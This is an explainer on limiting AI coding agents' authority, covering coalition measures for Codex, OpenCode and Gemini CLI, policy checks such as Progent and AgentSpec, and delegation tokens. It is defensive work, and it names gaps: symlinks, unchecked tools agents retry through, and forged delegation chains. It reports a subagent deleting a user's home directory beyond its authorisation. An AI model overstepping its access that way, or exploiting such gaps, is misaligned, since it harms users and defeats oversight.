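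Every outcome has a definition of success. A deletion, for instance, succeeds only if the intended files are gone and certain other files are still there. A set of participants is *sufficient* for an outcome if its members can bring it about without help from anyone else. It is a *minimal sufficient coalition* if removing any one member would make it insufficient, so it never includes someone who merely looks on.

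Let *X* be the list of outcomes and *H*(*x*) the minimal sufficient coalitions for outcome *x*, collected from every situation that the system's settings allow. An outcome is reachable if *H*(*x*) contains at least one coalition, and *X*ᵣ is the set of reachable outcomes. Let *m*(*x*) be the size of the smallest coalition in *H*(*x*). Three measures follow:

- The share of outcomes that the system can reach is *v* = |*X*ᵣ| / |*X*|.
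- The average number of participants required is *m̄* = Σ *m*(*x*) / |*X*ᵣ|, where the sum runs over the reachable outcomes.
- The weight of participant *p* is *a*(*p*) = (1 / |*X*|) Σ 1 / *d*(*p*, *x*), where the sum runs over the whole list and *d*(*p*, *x*) is the size of the smallest coalition in *H*(*x*) that includes *p*. An outcome that *p* has no necessary part in adds zero.

This example covers four outcomes on the data platform, where A's agent still has its broad maintenance role. The only other participant is a data steward, employed by the platform, who can approve or refuse requests but can't act on files. At first nobody consults the steward. Then the platform adopts a rule that the agent can delete files only with the steward's approval.

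| Outcome | Minimal coalitions before | Minimal coalitions after |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A's intermediate results | {agent} | {agent, steward} |
| Delete B's old measurements | {agent} | {agent, steward} |
| Stop C's nightly job | {agent} | {agent} |
| Enlarge the storage volume | none | none |

The volume can't grow, so *v* stays at 3/4. The average number of participants required rises from (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 to (2 + 2 + 1)/3 ≈ 1.67. The agent's weight falls from (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75 to (½ + ½ + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5, and the steward's rises from 0 to (½ + ½ + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The system can do as much as before, but the agent can do less of it alone.

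These gains disappear if the agent has any way of deleting B's measurements without involving the steward, because {agent} is then again a minimal coalition for that outcome and *m*(*x*) returns to 1. Complete mediation therefore matters as much here as it does for a single policy check.

The arithmetic also doesn't account for whom the participants answer to. If Group A had set up its own reviewing model in place of the steward, every figure would be the same, but B would be little better off, because A would in effect be approving its own request. B needs to know how many *principals* have to take part, which an analyst can find by counting all participants who answer to the same principal as one. Permissions spread over several agents also need to be assessed together, because they may look reasonable one by one but can be dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026)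 proposes a way to search for such combinations, though a positive result only marks a configuration for human review and doesn't show that harm has occurred.

Agents can start further agents, so there may be no end to the situations to examine. The proof of undecidability also relies on this unlimited creation. Chen and colleagues prove that the measures nonetheless depend on a finite number of situations. For each outcome, it is enough to keep one example of the smallest coalition overall and, for each class of participant, one example of the smallest coalition that includes that class. With *k* classes and |*X*| outcomes, that makes at most (*k* + 1)|*X*| situations, or 12 in the platform example. For participants' weights, the proof also assumes that all members of a class have the same opportunities. The proof shows that a suitable set of situations exists but gives no procedure for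 finding one in a real product, so the researchers had to read source code and run experiments.

### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes, from reading a private file to deploying software, and applied the list to OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They examined three configurations of Codex, two of OpenCode and eight of Gemini CLI (four modes, each with and without a model that reviews the agent's actions). They also showed by experiment that every outcome could be achieved under at least some conditions. The table gives the number of outcomes by the fewest participants each requires.

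| Configuration | One | Two | Three | Not reachable | *v* | *m̄* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask; Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 0.997 | 1.47 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode Build; OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 0.896 | 1.00 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.86 |
| Gemini Default, with reviewer | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.84 |
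| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.69 |
| Gemini Auto-edit, with reviewer | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 0.922 | 2.67 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.01 |
| Gemini Yolo, with reviewer | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 0.922 | 1.99 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.09 |
| Gemini Plan, with reviewer | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 0.127 | 1.95 |

Despite its name, Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 that Codex can already reach in its other modes. The main change is that the assistant no longer needs a reviewer. A human user reviews requests in Ask mode, and a second model, called Guardian, reviews them in Auto mode. The assistant can reach 53% of outcomes alone in either of those modes and 100% in Full Access, so its weight rises from (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764 to 1.

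Guardian has a weight of 0.457, nearly twice the user's 0.233 in Ask mode. Both are necessary for the same 279 outcomes, but Guardian can also bring about 134 by itself. Most of these only involve reading, though 27 change things such as the state of a running program or an open database transaction. Guardian's "read-only" profile limits what it can write to files but doesn't cover everything else a program can alter, so a reviewer that can run commands needs limits of its own.

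Codex combines two controls. As OpenAI explains, a *sandbox* sets technical boundaries on what commands can reach, and an approval policy decides when Codex must stop and ask before crossing them. Chen and colleagues compared the effects of inspecting requests and of the sandbox boundary on eight outcomes that involved deletion. Codex asks for approval when the assistant directly requests any of these deletions. In Ask and Auto, however, the reviewer was necessary only for the three outcomes with targets outside the assistant's workspace, where the sandbox also blocked access. The assistant could cause the other five, whose targets were inside the workspace, without the reviewer. This gives Group B a reason to insist that its files lie outside the boundary around A's agent, and not to rely on software that inspects the agent's commands.

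In OpenCode, the agent can reach the same 537 outcomes without the user in Plan mode as in Build mode. Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, which Google's *Policy engine* describes as strict and read-only. This mode removes the command shell, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. A command shell can start almost any other program on the machine, so one tool can account for hundreds of outcomes.

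The other three Gemini modes reach the same 552 outcomes but differ in how many require the user's confirmation: 473 in Default, 382 in Auto-edit and 7 in Yolo. Turning on the model reviewer leaves the 552 outcomes unchanged but adds one required participant to all except the 11 that finish before the review. In Yolo mode, this lowers the assistant's weight from 0.916 to 0.468.

### Copying authority and dividing it

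Adding a second agent makes the two keep each other in check only if the second agent's participation becomes necessary. Requiring the steward's approval divided the authority to delete B's measurements. If the platform instead gives A's agent a helper with the same maintenance role, it copies that authority. The minimal coalitions for deleting the measurements become {agent} and {helper}, so either can delete them alone, *m*(*x*) is still 1, and each has the weight that the first agent had before.

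Copying is common in current products. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a Codex subagent inherits the sandbox policy and the approval choices the user has made during the session. Each new assistant in Ask mode therefore has the same weight as the main one, 0.764, however many there are. Users can give custom subagents narrower permissions, such as read-only access.

In OpenCode, an agent's permissions control which subagents it may start, but each subagent then uses its own configured permissions, according to OpenCode's *Agents*. The Explore subagent is meant to search and read without editing files. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied, however, it could reach all 537 outcomes alone, as could the main agent.

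A copy can also be partial. Gemini CLI's Investigator has a weight of 0.115 without the model reviewer, and its help agent has a weight of zero. Claude Code was outside the study, but according to Anthropic, its built-in subagents inherit the main conversation's permissions with additional tool restrictions.

Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose each of four agents has a 1% chance of wrongly trying to delete B's measurements during a clean-up, and their mistakes are independent. If each can delete alone, the chance that B loses the data is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. If there is only one agent, and it needs approval from a steward who wrongly approves one bad request in ten, the chance is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

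### Limits of the measures

All three measures depend on the list of outcomes. Removing "enlarge the storage volume" from the platform's list would raise *v* from 0.75 to 1 without changing anything on the platform. The measures also weight every outcome equally, so destroying the only copy of B's measurements counts the same as clearing a terminal screen. Chen and colleagues describe equal weighting as a convention for comparing systems and allow for other weights. On a shared platform, each group could add the outcomes it fears most and say how much they matter to it. The groups could then look at those outcomes one by one instead of relying on the average.

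Mistakes in the analysis tend to make a system look safer than it is. If the researchers overlook a route to an outcome, they may undercount the reachable outcomes or overstate how many participants an outcome requires. The analysis can also become outdated when a product changes. In July 2026, OpenCode documented that its Build agent asked for approval before accessing anything outside the workspace, but by October its documentation listed such access as allowed by default. An operator would have to repeat the analysis after every update that affects permissions.

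Finally, the measures show what is possible, not what is likely. An agent with a weight of 1 won't necessarily misuse its authority, and requiring a reviewer lowers the risk only if the reviewer sometimes refuses. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as one full participant, however careless, so every figure in the platform example would be the same if the steward approved everything without looking. They also note that people accept most of the permission requests they see.

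## Checking each action against a policy

B and C can ask the platform to put a *policy check* between A's agent and the storage volume. This is software outside the model that tests each proposed action before it runs. A misleading note in a directory may change what the agent proposes, but it can't change a fixed rule in the policy.

### Following one call

Suppose A's agent has listed the largest directories it can find and proposes this call:

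`delete(path="/groups/A/scratch/archive/2025", recursive=true)`

The agent can't run the call itself. A separate program holds the storage volume's credentials and receives the tool's name and arguments. Before touching any files, it has to work out what the call would delete. The path starts in A's directory, but `archive` is a symbolic link, an entry that points to another place in the file system. Someone in A linked it to `/groups/B/raw` last year for easy access to B's data, so the call would delete B's old measurements. A check that read only the path's text would treat them as A's files. Other resources have aliases too, such as a database view that shows rows from somebody else's table.

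Next, the program looks up the rules for this tool and target. Rules can contradict each other, so it needs an order of precedence. It also needs a default for calls that no rule covers, and refusing them is the safer choice.

The program can then allow the call, deny it, ask a person, or limit it by running a reduced version, for instance one that skips everything outside A's directory. The program should decide when to ask, because agents judge this unreliably. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models the same situations as proposals to judge and as tasks to carry out. Every model chose to ask the user less often when carrying out tasks than when judging proposals, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

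Finally, the program records the proposed call, its real target, the principal behind the agent, the rule that applied and the outcome. If it recorded only the path that the agent supplied, another principal could search the log for its own directory and miss a call that reached that directory through a different path.

### Four kinds of rule

The outcome depends on what the rules refer to. Here is one rule of each common kind for A's agent:

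| Kind | Rule | Could the agent delete B's old measurements? |
|---|---|---|
| Role | An agent with the maintenance role may delete files on the volume. | Yes |
| Attribute | An agent may delete files that nobody has opened for six months. | Yes |
| Relationship | An agent may delete files in directories owned by the group it works for. | No |
| Task | For this request, the agent may delete the directories `run1` to `run5` in A's scratch space. | No |

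The platform currently uses the role rule. Attribute rules compare properties of the agent, the file and the circumstances. The attribute rule in the table fails to protect B because it checks age and doesn't check ownership. A rule that required the file's owner to match the agent's group would protect B.

Relationship rules rely on recorded facts about who is connected to what. OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation engine, stores each fact as a user, a relation and an object, such as "group A, owner, /groups/A". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) applies this approach to coding agents, using queries of the form Check(agent, can_view, resource). For a deletion on the platform, the engine would look for a chain of facts leading from A's agent through group A to the directory. No chain leads to B's directory, so the agent would not be allowed to delete it. The check depends on accurate records,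 however. If an administrator had listed A as the owner of the parent directory `/groups`, and ownership passed down to its contents, the agent could delete everyone's files.

Task rules can be the narrowest, but only if someone writes them well. The task rule "The agent may delete old files until 10 terabytes are free" would let the agent delete B's measurements. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), designers have to apply least privilege at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, and which arguments the agent may pass to it. A's agent needs the delete tool, so the platform has to restrict the arguments.

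### Progent: rules over arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a check that works on arguments. Each of its rules names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it under stated conditions, and specifies a fallback for blocked calls. A rule for the platform might read:

`allow delete when path match "^/groups/A/scratch/"`

When the agent proposes a call, Progent selects the rules for that tool and puts the "forbid" rules first. It checks the call's arguments against each rule's conditions and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, it blocks the call. The fallback for a blocked call can end the run, consult the user, or return a message explaining the refusal.

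A language model writes the policy from the user's request and the list of tools. It can also propose changes as the agent works, because an agent often learns what it needs only along the way. The information that prompts a change may come from an attacker, so Progent compares the old and new policies before applying the change. Let *C*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a *narrowing* if

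*C*(*P*′) ⊆ *C*(*P*).

Progent applies narrowings automatically and treats every other change as an expansion that needs approval, so the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals. To tell the two apart, it uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver searches for arguments that *P*′ would allow and *P* would not. For example, restricting deletions to `run1` is a narrowing, while adding `/groups/B/raw` is an expansion.

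Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt-injection benchmarks: AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office work, and ASB, which covers ten further scenarios. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer, and the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the policy to simulate a careless user. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 1.0% when Progent checked the calls. The corresponding figures for ASB were 70.3% and 3.9%. The agent completed its tasks about as often as before. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and careful human review of the policy and its expansions reduced it to zero. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models are harder to attack even without Progent. For Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 6.8%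 to 0.5%.

These results concern attackers, but B is at greater risk from an agent that misreads an honest request. If the model that writes the policy also mistakes B's old directory for junk, Progent will enforce the mistaken policy. Progent's conditions can refer only to the call's arguments, so they can't check who owns a file. The rule above would allow the deletion through A's symbolic link unless other software had already resolved the link to the real path.

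Progent lets an organisation set fixed policies that outrank those written for a task. B could ask the platform to set one that forbids deletions in `/groups/B`. The prohibition has to be explicit, because any call the fixed policy doesn't cover passes to the task policy, which may allow it.

### AgentSpec: rules that run code

The rules that Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, propose consist of an event that triggers the rule, conditions to check, and a response. This one would protect B and C (the exclamation mark means "not"):

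```
rule @protect_other_groups
trigger delete
check !owned_by_requesting_group
enforce stop
end
```

AgentSpec can intervene before an action, after its result, and when the agent declares the task finished. If the event named in a rule occurs and all the rule's conditions are true, AgentSpec carries out the rule's response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider returns the decision to the model, which the rule was supposed to restrain.

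Each condition in AgentSpec is an ordinary Python function, so `owned_by_requesting_group` can follow links and look up the owner. But because conditions can contain any Python code, no solver can reliably compare two sets of these rules the way Progent's solver compares its policies. Unlike Progent, AgentSpec allows an action unless a rule applies, so it protects B only against actions that somebody foresaw.

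Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. They gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and it tried to run code in 422 cases. In 58 of these, the code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. The rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers then judged about 17% of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The experiment provides no evidence about deletion, because the agent ran no code for any of the 30 instructions to delete sensitive files.

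The rules cut a robot-controlling agent's rate of hazardous actions from as much as 79% to zero in all ten categories tested. The agent's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the coding agent's runs averaged 25 seconds.

### Deriving permissions from the request

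In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) address a weakness in OAuth, the standard that websites use to let an application act for a user. An OAuth permission covers an *operator*, such as transferring money, rather than a specific *operation*, such as transferring $100 to Bob. They argue that adding finer permissions can't fix this, because amounts and recipients combine in endless ways and some values become known only during the task.

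Their system, PAuth, treats the user's request as the permission:

1. The user signs the text of the task, which prevents the agent from altering it, and every server involved receives a copy.
2. Each server uses its own language model to translate the text into a short program in a restricted language. Ordinary software then extracts the part that determines the call this server should expect. Sharma and colleagues call this part a *natural-language slice*.
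3. Whenever a server returns a value, it attaches a signed record, called an *envelope*, of how the value came about.
4. A server that receives a call checks the envelopes, recalculates the expected arguments, and accepts only an exact match. Anything else prompts a question to the user.

For example, a user asks the agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000. Citi provides a signed balance of $1,200. Chase then accepts a payment of $300 to Citi, but asks the user if the agent tries to pay Citi $301 or send $300 to anyone else.

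The evaluation used 100 tasks and 634 calls that departed from them by changing an argument, using an unrelated tool or skipping a condition. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. It let 71 of the tasks through without a question in their original wording, and all 100 after the researchers added the missing details to the vague ones. The tests replayed correct runs, so they show that PAuth doesn't obstruct an agent that does everything right, but not how often a live agent would finish. Four language models correctly translated every task they received, for $0.002 to $0.038 per task.

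Group A's request, "Make room for the new dataset", is vague because it names no files, so PAuth would have to question the user about the deletions until somebody rewrote the request. That would be useful, but the questions would go to someone in A. If that person signed a request naming B's directory, the deletion would match it. PAuth checks whether the agent is doing what A asked, but not whether A was entitled to ask for it. Sharma and colleagues assign the second check to a separate layer of access control, which B would still need.

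A permission that fits the task can also last longer than the agent needs it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes coding agents that keep access to a file after finishing the step that required it, and proposes a monitor that withdraws access when the step ends. On the platform, the monitor would withdraw delete permission from A's agent as soon as enough space was free.

### Who writes the rules

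People can write a few rules that apply to everyone, but writing a new set for every request is impractical, so Progent and PAuth both depend on a model for this. The model can omit a permission the task needs, in which case the policy is not *sufficient*, or include one the task doesn't need, in which case it is not *tight*.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties with a benchmark called AuthBench. (Sharma and colleagues' AuthBench is an unrelated benchmark.) For each of 120 terminal tasks, a model reads the task and decides which files the agent may read, write or execute. Leading models often left out permissions that the task required while granting others that were unnecessary or sensitive. Making a model more cautious or more generous overall can't correct both mistakes. More reasoning only made each model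 more consistent in its own kind of error.

Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might need, then questioned each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

Wang and colleagues had similar trouble when OpenAI's o1 wrote the AgentSpec rules. Its rules caught 87% of risky code but tended to cover only the files and directories in its examples. For the robot, the rules caught only 71% of the hazards, though 96% of what they blocked was hazardous. o1 is now old, and its successors would probably do better. On the platform, a model given examples of B's `raw` directory might write rules that leave C's `originals` unprotected.

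Another approach, used in Claude Code's auto mode, has a model judge each action without written rules. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's figure of 0.4% for wrongly blocked actions. But *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that the model missed 17% of a selected set of 52 actions that went too far.

Models do much better at following rules than at inventing them. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit policy, they were 97.3% to 100% accurate. So it would make sense for B and C to write down the few rules they care about most and let models fill in the details of each task.

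### Can permissions fit every task?

Kanchi's view that least privilege for each task is unachievable at scale has some support. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may produce permissions broader than the user intended. Noyan's large reduction in exposure and Sharma and colleagues' perfect score on precisely worded tasks are evidence against this view. Sharma and colleagues regard ambiguity as a separate problem, which an agent can reduce by restating the request for the user to confirm. Someone must still settle the details before PAuth can enforce them.

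Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, raises a different difficulty, which is that the smallest set of permissions may not exist. Let *M*(*s*) be the operations that permission *s* allows, and let a grant *F* be a set of permissions. The grant allows

*A*(*F*) = ⋃ *M*(*s*), taken over every *s* in *F*,

and it is sufficient for a task *T*, itself a set of operations, if *T* ⊆ *A*(*F*). One grant is smaller than another if it allows only part of what the other does. Two sufficient grants can each allow something that the other doesn't, and then neither is smaller.

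Xu tested tasks built from the structure of the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, had no single smallest grant, as did 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. How often working agents meet this problem depends on what people ask them to do. In one Google example, an agent needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, a data service, and either of two permissions is sufficient. One covers 286 operations, including changing BigQuery data. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations across many more services.

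The data platform could easily have the same problem. Suppose it offers one permission to delete anything in A's directory and another to delete intermediate results anywhere on the volume. Either would let the agent remove A's intermediate results, but the first would also endanger A's original data, and the second would also endanger B's and C's intermediate results. A might reasonably consider the second permission smaller, while B and C would consider the first smaller.

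Models don't choose well among permissions. Xu tested six models in 1,708 decisions. They picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but in 22.1% of decisions another option matched or beat their choice on all four measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

The evidence suggests that software can fit permissions to a task when somebody describes the task precisely, and that vague tasks will keep producing errors or questions. B doesn't have to wait for that problem to be solved. A rule against deleting another group's files is the same for every task, so the platform can write it once. The platform can also refuse to load any dataset that would leave less than 3 terabytes free for the nightly jobs. Fitting permissions to the task adds protection in case these general rules have gaps, and it also protects A from its own agent.

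### Where the checks fail

The way a check is installed can prevent complete mediation. When Progent runs as a proxy, a separate program that passes messages between the agent and outside tools, it can't check the agent's built-in tools, because they don't use the proxy. Developers can cover these tools by adding Progent to the agent's own code. Leaving a tool unchecked is more dangerous because Progent's usual refusal message encourages the agent to try other tools or arguments. This is helpful if every tool is checked, but otherwise the agent could use an unchecked tool to do what Progent just refused.

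The operating system can block many such routes at once, as Codex's sandbox does for files outside the agent's workspace. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents under limits on network access, files and privileges. These limits apply to every process in the environment, so an agent can't get around them by starting another program.

Other failures come from rules that specify an operation but not whose resource it may affect. Sharma and colleagues tried calls that kept the permitted operation but changed its arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and OAuth-style permissions allowed all of them. Risk ratings can hide the same problem. Xu found two Microsoft permissions that would each let an agent list and create access grants. One covers 355 kinds of request and the other covers 11, yet Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level. On the platform, a rule allowing "deletion,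 but no changes to access rights" would leave B's measurements open to deletion, even though it might look careful to an administrator.

A check can also fail by refusing too much. When o1 was told to prevent dangerous pouring, it wrote an AgentSpec rule that banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Even correct refusals can cause problems. In *Permission Denied*, agents that couldn't finish under the restrictions tended to run out of time or produce wrong solutions instead of stopping early. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

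Asking a person in doubtful cases avoids some wrongful refusals, but only if the person reads the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so it makes sense to let the rules settle routine cases and save questions for unusual ones, such as a deletion in another group's directory. If frequent refusals keep a team from getting its work done, the team will ask an administrator for a broader role, like the one A's agent still has because nobody revoked it.

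## Passing on authority that can only shrink

Group A's agent may hand part of the clean-up to a second agent, a helper, which needs some authority of its own before it can delete anything. In July 2026 a user asked a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI traced the loss to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had never authorised. On the data platform, A's agent should be able to give a helper part of its authority, and the helper should not be able to expand that part into the whole.

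### Acting as someone or on their behalf

An agent that works for a person can present itself to other software in two ways. In *impersonation*, it uses the person's credential or a new one that identifies only that person. In *delegation*, it uses a separate credential that identifies both the person and the agent, usually with fewer rights than the person has. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020) set out the distinction in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard.

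Suppose a researcher in Group A lets the agent use her login. The agent could then delete A's files but not B's, so B's files would be safer than they are under the agent's maintenance role. But the platform's log would list all the agent's deletions under her name, and an administrator could stop the agent only by locking her out too. The agent could also delete A's original data, which the clean-up doesn't require. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database used Crane's token similarly.

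Delegating authority doesn't necessarily reduce it. A delegated credential can carry every right its principal has, and Jones and colleagues also allow an impersonating credential to have a limited scope, last only a short time or work only once. Reducing authority is a separate step called *attenuation*, which means passing on a credential with fewer powers than the one held.

### Adding restrictions to a macaroon

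A *capability token* is an unforgeable credential that specifies what its holder may do. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes capability tokens whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued them. These tokens rely on a keyed hash, a function HMAC(*k*, *m*) that turns a secret key *k* and a message *m* into a short string. Nobody can feasibly compute the string without the key, or recover the key from the string.

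To issue a macaroon, the platform picks a random identifier *n* and computes a signature from *n* and a secret key *K* that only the platform knows:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *n*).

A holder who wants to add a restriction *c*ᵢ attaches it to the token and replaces the old signature with

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).

Each signature is thus the key for computing the next one. Suppose A's agent holds a macaroon with the signature *s*₀ and all the powers of its maintenance role. Before passing a copy to the helper, it adds three restrictions:

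| Step | Restriction | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c*₁: the operation is "delete" | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁) |
| 2 | *c*₂: the file's owner is A | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂) |
| 3 | *c*₃: the date is 5 December 2026 | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, *c*₃) |

The helper receives *n*, the three restrictions and *s*₃, and sends them with each request to delete a file. The platform looks up the key for *n*, recomputes the signatures from *s*₀ to *s*₃, and compares the last one with the helper's. If they match, it checks that the request is a deletion, that the file belongs to A and that the date is right. The platform can look up the file's real owner at this point, so A's symbolic link to B's measurements would fail *c*₂.

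Suppose the helper tries to carry on the next day. It can remove *c*₃ from the list, but the platform will then expect the signature *s*₂, which the helper has never had and can't work out from *s*₃. Removing *c*₂ instead would require HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₃), which the helper can't compute because it doesn't have *s*₁ either. Changing "A" to "B" in *c*₂ fails for the same reason.

The helper can add a restriction because it holds *s*₃, the key for the next step. If it adds "the file's owner is B", however, the token no longer permits anything, because every restriction has to hold and no file can belong solely to A and also solely to B.

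A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service, a feature that Birgisson and colleagues consider their main innovation. For example, the agent could make the token valid only when it is presented with a recent statement from the platform's login service that the helper's user is still a member of A.

Only a service that holds *K* can verify a macaroon, which is fine for a single platform but awkward between organisations that don't want to share secret keys. A macaroon is also a *bearer* credential, so anyone who copies the helper's token can use it, within its restrictions.

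The more serious problem for Group B is that A's agent still has *s*₀, so it can delete B's measurements even though the helper can't. The platform should therefore add "the file's owner is A" before it gives the agent any token, so that neither the agent nor its helpers ever hold a signature without that restriction. It also has to withdraw the maintenance role. Otherwise the agent could ignore the narrow token and act through the role, as a confused deputy does.

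### What token exchange leaves open

Organisations that already use OAuth are more likely to rely on token exchange than on macaroons. The agent sends an authorisation server a token that identifies its principal, and can add a second token that identifies whoever will act. It can also ask for particular permissions, called *scopes*, at particular services. The server checks the tokens and issues a new one. The new token may carry less authority than the original, but the standard doesn't require it to.

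A single request for several scopes at several services covers every combination of scope and service, as Jones and colleagues explain, so it can easily ask for too much. Suppose separate services hold A's and B's files, and an agent needs to delete some of A's files and read some of B's. If the agent makes one request for "read" and "delete" at both services, it also asks for permission to delete B's files. A separate request for each service would avoid this.

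The new token can record who has acted so far. In an example from *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* (2026), a token identifies Alice as the user, agent B as the current actor, and agent A, nested inside, as the previous actor. However, the standard makes earlier actors "informational only", so a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the current actor and the token's top-level contents. The record also omits what each actor was allowed to do, so a service can't use it to check whether authority grew from one actor to the next.

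The history can even be false. The July draft *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) points to a weakness, disclosed in February, that lets a compromised intermediary obtain a properly signed token recording a chain of delegation that never occurred. The server's signature proves only that the server issued the token, not that each handoff took place. If the platform copied the history into its log, Group B might blame a deletion on an agent that had nothing to do with it.

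Exchanging a token leaves the old one valid and doesn't closely link it to the new one, so cancelling the agent's token doesn't necessarily cancel the helper's.

### The drafts of 2026

Engineers have published many proposals for closing these gaps as *Internet-Drafts*, which are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains OAuth. A draft is not a standard, and it expires after six months unless someone updates it. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation, and notes that in June 2026 the IETF's OAuth group formally took on the topic of agents acting for users.

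The four below are all individual proposals. Two of them expire this month unless their authors update them.

| Draft | Server involved in each handoff | Main addition | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, version 00 | Yes | Signed record of what each handoff allowed | 8 December 2026 |
| Niyikiza, version 01 | No | Agents narrow tokens themselves, down to tools and arguments | 17 December 2026 |
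| Sweeney, version 00 | Yes | Immediate cancellation of a token and everything derived from it | 29 January 2027 |
| Asor, version 01 | No | Fixed procedure for checking a whole chain offline | 7 March 2027 |

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) adapts the idea behind macaroons to public-key signatures. Each agent has a private key, and each token is tied to the key of the agent meant to use it. A's agent can sign a narrower token for the helper without contacting a server. The helper presents the chain of tokens, from the first to its own, and proves that it holds the private key that matches its token. Any service that knows the first issuer's public key can check the chain, so no one has to share a secret.

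Here the helper gets a copy of every earlier token, including the agent's broader one, whereas with a macaroon it never gets the earlier signatures. When Neil Madden raised this on the OAuth mailing list, Niyikiza replied that the helper can't use the broader token without the agent's private key. An attacker who steals that key gets all of the agent's authority until the token expires or somebody revokes it.

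Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, gives exact rules for when one token is no broader than another. If *P* is the parent token and *C* the child, then *C* ≤ *P* requires that:

- *P* covers every operation that *C* allows.
- Every limit in *P* also appears in *C*, at least as strictly.
- *C* expires no later than *P*.
- *C* permits no longer a chain than *P*.

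Suppose the parent token allows all file operations on paths beginning with `/groups/A/`, for files of up to 2 terabytes. A child token that allows only deletion in `/groups/A/scratch/` must also include a size limit of 2 terabytes or less. If it doesn't include one, the service must reject it, because a missing limit means no limit. Each child contains a hash of its parent, so nobody can attach it to a different, broader token. As with Progent's path rules, the service must resolve symbolic links before checking paths.

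The checking procedure is still incomplete. It requires a trusted key to have signed the first token but doesn't specify whose key must sign the later ones. In Niyikiza's draft, only the holder of the parent token's key may create a child token.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the authorisation server and has it sign a record of each handoff. The record states who delegated to whom and with what scope, which must be no wider than the scope of the previous handoff. The delegating agent can sign the record too, so that neither it nor the server can invent or deny a handoff alone. The server can also pause and ask the user, for instance the first time an agent delegates to a new helper.

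Sweeney goes further and routes every use of a credential through a server, so agents never hold the underlying credentials and a whole tree of delegations can be cancelled at once. With offline checking, a service may accept a cancelled token until it next fetches the list of cancellations, as Asor acknowledges.

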